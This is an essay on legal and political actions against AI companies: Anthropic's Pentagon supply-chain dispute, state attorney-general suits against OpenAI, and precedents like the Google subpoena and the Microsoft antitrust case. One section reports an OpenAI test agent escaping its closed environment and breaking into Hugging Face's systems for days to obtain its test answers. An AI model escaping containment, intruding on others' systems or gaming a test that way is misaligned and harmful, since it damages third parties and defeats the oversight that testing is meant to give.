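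In her Fifth Amendment ruling, Judge Lin thought that Anthropic could readily have corrected the department's misunderstanding about backdoors if officials had shown it their reasoning first. She also noted that the procurement statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as covering covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms.

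She decided to set aside the designation and bar the government from carrying out the sanctions. The department can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Lawfare, a national security law publication, published a similar argument, that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

### The government's case

The government did much better in Washington, where Anthropic had to challenge the designation made under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On April 8, 2026, three judges of the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend that designation during the case but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against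 having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

On September 25 the same judges ruled two to one for the government. The D.C. Circuit's decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gives the strongest version of the government's argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude as well as into its contracts, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. A commander who is unsure whether a tool will work has good reason not to depend on it, even if its maker means no harm.

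The statute's wording helped the government because it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, while the law in the California case refers to "an adversary". According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority held that the definition does not require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, and warned that under the majority's reading any contractor willing and able to enforce unwelcome limits would count as a risk.

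The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion hurt the company, but he found no causal link between them. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract in 2025. After Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, the department kept negotiating and acted only when he refused the clause.

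The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same history. Judge Lin reasoned that because the department had long tolerated the limits, something else must have provoked it. Judge Katsas reasoned that the refusal must have been the cause, because the department had long tolerated the advocacy. But in early 2026 the department insisted on its new clause, Anthropic refused, and their quarrel became public. The timing alone can't show whether the refusal or the public quarrel was the cause.

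The scope of the sanctions is better evidence of retaliation. Refusing a military contract term might justify excluding Claude from military systems, the measure before the D.C. Circuit, but it does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated private work. The memorandum's complaints about the press are also hard to explain as concerns about reliability. The evidence of retaliation is therefore stronger for the wider sanctions than for the military exclusion, though officials may have had mixed motives for both.

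The two rulings left one designation struck down and the other standing. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

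### The export-control order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, the federal government issued an export-control order on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

The date gives some reason for suspicion. Judge Lin had blocked the earlier sanctions on March 26 with a preliminary injunction, which holds until the final ruling. The injunction left the government free to use any lawful power it had held before the dispute, so an administration that still wanted to punish Anthropic would have had a motive to turn to a different law.

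There are also reasons to be cautious about the charge of favoritism. After briefing senior officials, Anthropic announced Mythos in April and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. A model that helps defenders find weaknesses in software could help attackers too, so a government might want to control its export whoever made it. Officials were also interested in working with Anthropic that spring, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to shut the company out. The case for favoritism would be much stronger if the government treated equally capable models from other companies differently and nothing about Anthropic's models explained the difference.

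Amazon reportedly held talks with the White House before the order, so a competitor may have influenced it. But Amazon had reasons both to oppose the order and to support it. It has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so it loses if Anthropic loses foreign customers. It also develops its own AI models, which could pick up some of that business. The reported talks don't show which interest Amazon was pursuing, or whether it asked for anything. If it requested the order or supplied the evidence, the order would count as prompted by a rival.

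### What carries over to state safety law

One objection is that none of these actions enforced a safety law. The Pentagon acted as a customer, and the export order was a security measure. In the Pentagon dispute, the government punished a company for keeping safety limits, whereas a state attorney general would normally sue a company for having too few or for breaking its promises.

Unlike the federal executive, a state attorney general cannot order a company's customers to leave it, and needs a court to impose a penalty. Judges also defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did, but they have much less reason to defer to a state that alleges a company filed a report late. The Anthropic case is therefore a poor guide to how often attorneys general abuse their powers.

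The Anthropic case is a better guide to how quickly an official accusation can do damage. Judge Lin recorded that, before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the sanctions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A state investigation would probably frighten fewer customers.

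The constitutional protection against retaliation also covers retaliation by state officials. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a precedent Judge Lin cited, the gun-rights group accused a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its views. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to go forward. The same department will receive AI companies' incident reports under the RAISE Act.

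Such a claim would often be harder to prove against an attorney general. Trump and Hegseth published their hostility, and Michael put complaints about the press into the official justification. An attorney general with the same motive could send a subpoena that mentioned only consumer protection, and the company would have to find evidence of the motive elsewhere.

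## The view that the state cases are ordinary enforcement

Attorneys general who have acted against OpenAI describe their cases as routine consumer protection. They allege that ChatGPT has hurt people and that OpenAI broke state law by selling it as safe. On this view, suing the maker of the most popular chatbot no more implies a hidden motive than suing the maker of a defective car seat does.

Defenders of the cases add that somebody has to restrain AI companies, because federal officials have been slow to do so. Voters elect most state attorneys general and can remove one who abuses the office. Defenders also suspect that companies complain about politics because it is easier than answering the allegations.

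The point about federal officials is partly right. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that AI companies would get "no liability shield" for safety risks, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). That leaves states and injured people free to sue, but it does not commit any federal agency to suing. However, Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) mentioned federal as well as state inquiries into chatbots.

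### Florida's inquiry and lawsuit

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of the company in April 2026, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. Prosecutors had read conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people in April 2025.

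On June 1 Uthmeier filed a separate civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom Florida wants to hold personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is based mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It also includes claims for negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, which makes a company responsible for a harmful product without proof that it was careless.

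Florida alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe while ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company. According to the complaint, the chatbot helped people plan shootings, encouraged suicide and collected children's data without their parents' consent. One of the state's examples is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Other allegations apply to the whole industry. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites an international study that found errors in about 45 percent of answers about world events from AI chatbots, including ChatGPT.

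Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted each misled user as a violation, 100,000 users would expose OpenAI to $1 billion in penalties, a thousand times the maximum for one violation under California's SB 53. Florida also disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it easier to keep the case before a state judge and jury because defendants can often move cases that rest on federal law into federal court.

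OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into ChatGPT, including a tool that estimates a user's age, a stricter version for minors and parental controls. It also said it had cooperated with the police over the two shootings in which the accused had consulted ChatGPT, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. Florida alleges that the free version has no age check. OpenAI's records should show how the age tool worked and when the company introduced it.

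The suit came after Florida's House blocked Governor Ron DeSantis's efforts to regulate AI. DeSantis had proposed an AI bill of rights in December 2025, but the House, although led by his own party, sided with President Trump. According to Schwartz's *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids*, Uthmeier has since become one of the industry's main opponents.

Florida already had a law against deceiving consumers, and the House did not repeal it when it declined to add new duties for AI companies. Uthmeier's defenders can cite this against any charge that he is using the courts to get around lawmakers. He also acted against the position of his party's president, which makes it harder to believe that the White House steered him.

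### The 42-state subpoena

On June 12, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James, a Democrat, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 attorneys general. They wanted records on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, its handling of health data, and its treatment of minors and older people. They also asked about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general.

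The process was ordinary for a multistate investigation, in which several attorneys general share evidence and usually let one or two states lead. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a lawyer's article in theinnovationattorney, points out that offices have worked this way for decades. In February 2025, 16 months before the states sent the subpoena, the National Association of Attorneys General published an analysis of how existing consumer and privacy laws apply to AI, so the states already had a general plan for AI cases.

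The states had warned the industry in a December 2025 letter to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others (Harvey 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Six months later, OpenAI became the first company known to have received a subpoena. Others may have received one without announcing it, since neither side has to make an investigative subpoena public.

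### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an AI agent could carry out cyberattacks. The agent got out of its closed test environment, reached the internet and spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to its test. OpenAI worked out that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and told the FBI, according to an August 3 letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

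Fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, signed that letter, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They asked it to preserve its records and to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it could test safely. The letter could not force OpenAI to stop, and stopping would remove one way for the company to learn how dangerous its models are.

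Three weeks later Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, who had signed the letter, issued a subpoena under his state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. His *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* contains 16 requests. They cover the intrusion, any similar incidents and OpenAI's rules for testing models safely, and one is for the names of employees who had raised safety concerns.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, announced a formal investigation of the intrusion the same month. He served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry complied with California law.

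OpenAI had published its own account of the incident, calling it a security problem that it was working with Hugging Face to address. In October the company said it was reviewing its models for similar behavior and had found nothing close to the July incident, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion, so the states do not have to prove it happened. But consumer protection law fits the case poorly, because the victim was another company and the agent was not a product anyone had bought. A state would probably have to show that OpenAI misled its customers about how safely it develops and tests models.

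California's SB 53 fits the subject better, and it was the only one of the three frontier safety statutes that was in force. But without a death or injury, the intrusion would most likely count as a critical safety incident only under the provision on models that deceive their developers. A court might have to decide whether the exception for tests designed to provoke deception covers a test of hacking skill. California could instead ask whether OpenAI had followed its own published safety framework.

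### The October lawsuits

On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The states coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Six of the eight attorneys general had signed the August letter.

Like Florida, they mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, fed delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Montana added a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

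Some of the states' claims and demands go much further. Idaho alleged "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. A state can prove that an advertisement was misleading without proving that civilization is at risk, and a judge in a consumer case may be reluctant to set rules for AI research.

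OpenAI answered that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. It said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and nearly nine in ten use it for things like learning and finding information. In August it had released a version for teenagers with stronger protections, and all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. But an average is weak evidence about the few heavy users whose cases prompted the lawsuits, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

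OpenAI said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). It has a commercial reason to want this, because competitors can win over its users if it alone has to add age checks or slow its releases. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state that required stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, and it quickly urged competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has settled with the states therefore has a reason to want them to pursue its competitors next.

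Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23. Attorney General Ken Paxton asked the court to make OpenAI block minors from ChatGPT and get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for each new model. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign for the US Senate.

Paxton's press release listed the harms of ChatGPT in nearly the same words as Florida's complaint in June. The lawyer Ashley Keller represents both states, and his firm, Keller Postman, earlier helped Texas win a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta. Private lawyers can save an attorney general's office a lot of work by reusing a case from another state. When they do, similar suits from several states may reflect a few law firms' choice of target more than each office's own judgment.

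### Whether the states single out OpenAI

By late October 2026, ten states had sued OpenAI, nine of them with Republican attorneys general. To help judge whether that is unusual, the table lists the main state investigations and lawsuits since 2025, including those involving other companies. It leaves out warning letters and Delaware's subpoena to OpenAI.

| Target | Republican officials | Democratic officials | Both parties jointly |
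|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Florida's criminal investigation and suit; Alabama's subpoena; suits by Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia and Texas | California's investigation; Arizona's suit | 42-state investigation led by New York |
| Character.AI | Kentucky's suit | Pennsylvania's complaint, which the governor's office published | – |
| xAI | – | California's investigation of Grok | – |
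| Meta | Texas's child-safety case | – | $18 billion settlement over Facebook and Instagram |

According to Bloomberg Law, the first state action against an AI chatbot was Kentucky's suit in early 2026 against the maker of Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. OpenAI was therefore not the states' first target. Chat GPT Is Eating the World lists Pennsylvania among the states that have sued OpenAI, but the complaint it links to, from May 2026, is against Character.AI.

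Counting lawsuits overstates how differently states have treated the companies. The eight October suits were one coordinated action, and Texas reused material from Florida's case. Grouped this way, states have run two or three campaigns against OpenAI and two against Character.AI, a much smaller company. But each of the ten attorneys general decided to sue and could have picked a different company.

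Meta's settlement also shows that the states do not save their hardest cases for OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, pointed out that forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, far more than have sued OpenAI. But those claims concerned social media, and none of the suits in the table is about Meta's chatbots.

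The comparison with xAI is the most awkward one for defenders of this view. In January 2026 Bonta opened an investigation into reports that people had used Grok to create thousands of sexualized images of women and children without their consent (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). Sexual images of children are about as serious as a consumer case gets, and Paxton had made child safety one of his main causes. He sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox within a year, but Texas took no action against Musk over Grok. Attorneys general might have had good reasons to wait, since the images raise different legal questions from false safety claims and another state was already investigating. But Texas sued OpenAI even though other states had already done so.

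### Why OpenAI came first

Market share is the simplest explanation for why states would pursue OpenAI. The states allege that ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, so an office that wants to protect as many people as possible with one case would start with OpenAI. A company with more users will also draw more complaints, even if its product is no more dangerous than others. Market share explains why OpenAI would be among the first companies an office pursued, but not why the office would pursue no others.

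Known incidents explain more of the choice to target OpenAI. Besides the shootings and the Raine case, dozens of private plaintiffs have sued the company, and their lawyers have already found witnesses and chat logs that a state can use. OpenAI is also the only developer on the list known to have had an agent break into another company for days. Incidents are a proper ground for choosing a target because they show harm and provide evidence, but the Grok images were a known incident too.

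The June subpoena looked suspicious because it came only days after OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to list may settle to end an investigation it has to disclose, so the filing gave the states more leverage.

But the listing doesn't explain why the coalition chose OpenAI. Anthropic had filed for a listing at about the same time, at a valuation of roughly $965 billion, according to Harvey. SpaceX, which now runs the business behind Grok, started trading on the day of the subpoena. Both were as exposed to bad news as OpenAI, and the coalition is not known to have subpoenaed either one. Some states were also looking into OpenAI before the filing. On April 29, six weeks before the subpoena, Iowa asked for permission to hire a private law firm to investigate the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026).

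Iowa's request points to money as another motive. The state proposed to hire the firm, Kibler Fowler & Cave, for a contingent fee, so the firm would be paid only if the state recovered money. A lawyer working on those terms will naturally prefer a rich defendant with many users. The request also mentioned "complex antitrust questions", although the October suits mainly concern consumer protection. Meta's $18 billion settlement, less than two months before those suits, would have made technology companies even more attractive as defendants. The fee arrangement could push an office toward suing OpenAI even if no rival or politician were involved.

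The evidence fits a general partisan motive badly. Democrats lead two of the investigations, and British Columbia, which has no stake in American party politics, sued OpenAI in September. The Republican attorneys general who sued were at odds with a Republican administration that had objected to state regulation of AI and signed an agreement for OpenAI to supply the Pentagon.

Republican offices filed all the suits except Arizona's, while most Democratic offices were still investigating. Some Republican offices may simply have been more ready to sue early, using private lawyers. A narrower political motive remains possible in Texas, where a competitor of OpenAI was funding the attorney general's campaign, but that would explain only one of the ten lawsuits.

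Elections are a weaker safeguard than the defenders suggest. Voters rarely hear about the cases an attorney general chose not to bring, and suing a large company from another state is unlikely to lose an attorney general many votes. Paxton sued 11 days before an election in which he was a candidate, and the publicity would have helped him whether or not the case had merit.

The people affected by a state case may not be able to vote against the official who brought it. If a Texas court required an evaluator to approve each new model, OpenAI would probably have to delay releases for customers in every state, and those outside Texas could not vote Paxton out.

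### Politics as a defendant's excuse

The defenders' last argument is that companies complain of weaponization to avoid answering the charges. A company can easily make this complaint on the day of the lawsuit, before anyone has seen the evidence, and its supporters may then stop asking whether the product hurt anyone.

Guilty and innocent companies would both make such a complaint, so it is weak evidence that a case is baseless. Suppose that nine in ten companies facing a baseless case would blame politics, and so would eight in ten facing a sound one. Someone who thought the two kinds of case equally likely would then raise their estimate that a particular case was baseless from 50 to 53 percent after hearing the complaint. These figures are invented, but any similar pair would give much the same result.

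Calling a company's complaint of selective enforcement an excuse also proves little, because an attorney general who brought a case for a donor would say the same thing. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that such a complaint can be at least partly right, and that a company can make it and still answer the charges.

OpenAI has made little use of the argument against the states. In its public replies it promised to cooperate, described its safeguards and asked for rules that cover everyone. Its remark about "not just one company" is the closest it came to claiming the states had singled it out, and it did not accuse any attorney general of acting for a competitor.

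To make a serious complaint of selective enforcement, a company would have to show that the office had passed over others that did the same thing. OpenAI could try to show that rival chatbots had weaker protections for teenagers and caused similar harm, and that the same attorneys general knew about it. It says many other AI products lack its protections, so it may already have some of this evidence. Even then, it would have to answer Florida's allegation about the free version's age check.

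## Does a rival's hand in a case show that the case is weak?

People who think safety law gives firms a weapon tend to count a competitor's involvement against a case. Those who see the state cases as ordinary enforcement reply that someone has to alert the authorities, and that competitors often know the most. The suits against OpenAI are too recent to settle the argument, so older cases with known outcomes are a better test.

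### Project Goliath

Late in 2014, hackers published a large store of emails stolen from Sony Pictures. Some concerned Google, which the film industry called "Goliath". *Leaked Sony emails reveal how much movie studios hate Google* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) reports that lawyers for several studios and their trade group, the Motion Picture Association of America, had been discussing how to get state prosecutors to act against Google for linking to pirated films.

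Two years earlier, Congress had dropped the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill the studios supported to block foreign pirate sites, after Google and many other websites protested. Google's general counsel, Walker (2014), called the new campaign a secret attempt to revive the bill. Citing press reports, he wrote that the studios had budgeted $500,000 a year for legal support and that the association later sought up to $1.175 million. The association hired the law firm Jenner & Block and funded the Digital Citizens Alliance, a group that also attacked Google.

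The emails show that the studios wanted state attorneys general to investigate Google. One report from February 2014 proposed that three to five attorneys general, "but Hood alone if necessary", should send Google investigative demands by mid-May, according to the Magnolia Tribune, a Mississippi news site. Jim Hood was Mississippi's attorney general. In a later email, an association lawyer named Fabrizio wrote that Hood's demand might put the studios in a position for "more serious discussions with Google". The demand was useful to them as a bargaining tool whether or not it turned up a violation.

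But the studios did not start Hood's quarrel with Google. He and other attorneys general had been complaining about illegal drug sales, counterfeit goods and piracy since late 2012 or early 2013. In May 2013 he threatened to urge his colleagues to subpoena the company, and he demanded a "24-hour link" through which attorneys general could ask Google to remove web pages. The February 2014 report came nine months later.

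The studios' lawyers were already helping Hood by November 2013, when he sent Google a ten-page letter. Google's staff could see from the file's properties that someone had written it on a Jenner & Block lawyer's computer, according to Parloff's *Google sues to block state AG Jim Hood’s probe* (2014). Hood had changed little before signing it. *Hollywood Funds SOPA Revival Through State Officials, Google and Internet Respond* (2014), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested that the studios' lawyers had also drafted some attorneys general's investigative demands, though the evidence for that was thinner.

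Hood made six demands in the letter, and Higginson (2016) listed them in *Google, Incorporated v. James M. Hood, III*, the final appeals court opinion. He wanted Google to promote authorized sites in its search results, label them, remove sites devoted to piracy, stop adding pages from repeat offenders, push pirate sites down the rankings, and warn users before they clicked on one. All six would have helped copyright owners, and none dealt with the drugs that Hood said children were buying through Google. State attorneys general also have no power to enforce copyright, which is a federal matter.

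### The subpoena and the courts

Hood issued his 79-page subpoena in October 2014, under Mississippi's consumer protection law. It contained 69 written questions and 141 requests for documents, and it defined "dangerous" content to include anything that could "tangentially" encourage activity that might lead to injury. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae the American Civil Liberties Union* (2015) pointed out that this could cover skydiving or a political protest, and that Google would have to hand over identifying details of people who had posted lawfully. One request sought every document about decisions to remove such videos or leave them up, with no date limit. Google had removed or blocked more than 180 million videos in 2014 alone.

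Google gave Hood about 100,000 pages and asked him to narrow his remaining requests. His office refused on December 17, and Google sued in federal court two days later.

Hood had his own reasons to investigate. In 2011 Google had agreed to forfeit $500 million for letting Canadian online pharmacies advertise to American customers. Federal law largely protects websites from liability for what other people post, but Hood said he was investigating "Google's content and Google's conduct" (Insurance Journal, 2016). He argued, for example, that Google's autocomplete feature steered users toward illegal sites and that the company shared advertising revenue with people who made videos promoting crimes.

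Hood said that the studios' association had "no major influence on my decision-making" and that he had never asked it a legal question. Reporters then found that he had spoken many times with its staff and lawyers. He later told the court that he had enlisted people with the expertise the case needed. The association said that it worked with law enforcement as many industries do. The studios claimed a free-speech right to petition officials, an argument that MediaPost covered in *Movie Studios Claim Right To Enlist Attorneys General Against Google*.

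Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia backed Hood on appeal, arguing that courts should not block legitimate investigations. They all had an interest in protecting a power they use themselves, so their support is weak evidence that Hood used it well.

Under pressure, Google blocked certain autocomplete suggestions, stopped running advertisements on videos about health and pharmacy topics, and gave Hood's office a fast way to report videos. The office reported seven, and Google quickly removed six. When a judge asked what the office had done to investigate those videos, Hood's lawyer could not name anything.

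On March 2, 2015, Judge Henry Wingate blocked the subpoena and barred Hood from suing or prosecuting Google over material that other people had posted. He gave his full reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order* (2015), which said Google had presented "significant evidence of bad faith". That evidence came from Hood's own conduct. Hood had told other attorneys general in June 2013 that he would call for subpoenas unless Google made the changes he wanted, and he issued his subpoena after Google refused. Wingate also thought Google would probably show that the subpoena was retaliation for protected speech, that it was too broad, and that federal law overrode much of it. He could have found bad faith on this evidence even if the studios had never been involved.

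Hood won the appeal on April 8, 2016, when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, lifted the injunction, ruling that Google had sued too early. Hood could not enforce the subpoena without going to a state court, where Google could raise all its objections. The judges expressed no opinion on whether the subpoena was reasonable. The Supreme Court's ruling for First Choice, the New Jersey nonprofit, has since given a company in Google's position a better chance of an early federal hearing, if it can show that the demand has already harmed its speech.

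Two weeks after his victory, Hood withdrew the subpoena, but he told Google that it still had to preserve its documents, as EFF (2016) reported. In July the two sides ended the lawsuit with a *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2016), which recorded that they would try to "collaborate" on harmful content online and left Hood's powers unchanged. No court decided whether Google had broken Mississippi law.

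Hood may have had a sound case somewhere in his 79-page subpoena. But if his office had been confident of that, it would probably have taken a narrower subpoena to state court once the injunction was lifted. Hood also knew about the main legal obstacle, the federal law that protects websites, because he and dozens of other attorneys general had asked Congress to change it in July 2013.

His later conduct is some evidence that he was not simply working for the studios. In January 2017 he sued Google over its tracking of students who used its school software (Herold, 2017, *Miss. AG Sues Google Inc. Over Student-Data Privacy*), a subject in which the studios had no obvious stake.

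Google could afford to fight, but EFF thought a similar campaign might bankrupt a smaller internet company. Such a company might well have given the studios what they wanted before anyone learned who had drafted the letter.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's competitors worked at least as hard on the case against it. In 1996 lawyers for Netscape, whose Navigator was then the leading web browser, gave the US Justice Department a long paper accusing Microsoft of using its Windows monopoly to crush Navigator. Sun Microsystems, Oracle and other companies later joined Netscape in a lobbying group, ProComp. ProComp enlisted Robert Bork, a conservative legal scholar who had spent much of his career arguing for less antitrust enforcement.

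In May 1998 the Justice Department, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued Microsoft. They argued that Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun's Java programming language might eventually let the same software run on any operating system, so buyers would no longer need Windows. Microsoft had allegedly tried to prevent this by restricting how computer makers could promote Navigator and by making deals with internet providers to favor its own browser. Netscape's chief executive was the government's first witness.

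In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. The court rejected a claim that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers, sent another claim back for reconsideration, and set aside an order to split the company in two. It also took the case away from the trial judge, who had secretly given interviews about it. Even so, Microsoft lost on the main issue before judges who had no reason to favor Netscape. Much of the most damaging evidence came from Microsoft's own emails.

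The Justice Department and nine of the states settled that November. Nine other states and the District of Columbia refused because they thought the terms were too weak. They wanted Microsoft to offer a version of Windows that let computer makers remove the browser and other features, to publish Internet Explorer's code, and to distribute Java with Windows. Executives from Sun, AOL, RealNetworks and other competitors testified for them.

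On November 1, 2002, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly rejected nearly all of these demands. She found little justification for many of them, and she objected to requirements that would mainly help particular competitors. The Java demand, for example, would have made Microsoft distribute a rival's product. Only Massachusetts pursued its appeal to the end, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in June 2004.

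The competitors had been right that Microsoft broke the law, but this did not make the remedies they supported good ones. Hood's November 2013 letter had a similar flaw, since it raised several dangers and then asked for help with only the one that mattered to the studios. An attorney general can check a competitor's factual claims against documents and witnesses, but a proposed remedy is harder to check because it requires predicting how a market will respond, and the competitor may be the only one offering a detailed prediction.

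Some competitors also collected money. Microsoft paid $750 million in 2003 to settle a private antitrust suit with AOL, which had bought Netscape, and agreed in 2004 to pay Sun nearly $2 billion to settle several disputes.

Netscape and its allies lobbied mostly in the open, but Oracle secretly hired detectives to investigate groups that defended Microsoft during the antitrust case. The detectives found that Microsoft had been funding some of those groups. The target of a case can hide its part in a public campaign as easily as a complainant can.

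### Posner's argument against the states

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading scholar of law and economics, had tried and failed to mediate the Microsoft case. In "Antitrust in the New Economy" (2001), he proposed ending the states' power to bring antitrust suits, except where a private buyer could sue, such as when companies had fixed the prices of goods they sold to the state.

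Posner gave two main reasons. He thought states lacked the resources to do much more than follow federal cases, and that their involvement made those cases harder to settle. He also thought competitors could influence state officials too easily. Suppose a company's competitor is a major employer and political force in another state. That state's attorney general can win local support by suing the company, while the people who bear the cost of a bad suit vote in other states.

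The Microsoft case gives this argument some support. The states that refused to settle included California, home of Netscape, Sun and Oracle, and Utah, home of the software company Novell. Microsoft's home state, Washington, never joined the suit. Texas, which had investigated early, dropped out just before the filing, after computer makers that sold Windows machines urged it not to join. But Iowa, Kansas and West Virginia also refused to settle, and none of them was home to a major Microsoft competitor.

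Posner's worry also fits Texas's suit against OpenAI. SpaceX, the company behind Grok, is based in Texas, while OpenAI is based in California. The fit is imperfect because OpenAI relies on very large data centers in Texas, which makes it a local economic interest too.

Harry First, a law professor at New York University who had run the antitrust bureau in New York's attorney general's office, defended the states in "Delivering Remedies" (2001). He argued that they recover money for consumers who have overpaid, which the federal agencies rarely do. Congress gave the states that power in 1976. Stephen Calkins, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in 2003 that states know local markets better and are better placed to get compensation to individuals and local institutions.

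Their arguments answer the claim that states add nothing, but they are weaker against the claim about local competitors. An office can recover money for consumers and still choose its targets to please a local employer. A better reply is that federal officials hear from competitors too. Netscape took its paper to the Justice Department, and a company with enough money can hire lobbyists in Washington as well as in its home state.

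The later history of the Microsoft settlement also helps the states' defenders. In January 2008, Kollar-Kotelly extended parts of the court's supervision because Microsoft was years late in giving competitors usable technical information. The states had requested the extension without the Justice Department's support. Under Posner's proposal, no state could have made that request.

Posner's remedy would also go much further in AI than in antitrust. If the states had lost their power to bring antitrust suits, federal agencies could still have enforced the law, but without attorneys general, nobody could sue for penalties under the three AI safety statutes.

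### Oracle, Herbalife and the tobacco settlement

Arizona sued Google in May 2020 for allegedly misleading people about location tracking. The Associated Press had reported in 2018 that Google stored some users' movements even after they turned off a setting called Location History, and the attorney general, Mark Brnovich, had opened an investigation soon afterward. Google blamed "competitors driving this lawsuit". Reporters focused on Oracle, which was fighting Google in court over code in the Android phone system and had already briefed Australian regulators on how Android collects location data. Few details of Oracle's contribution in Arizona are known.

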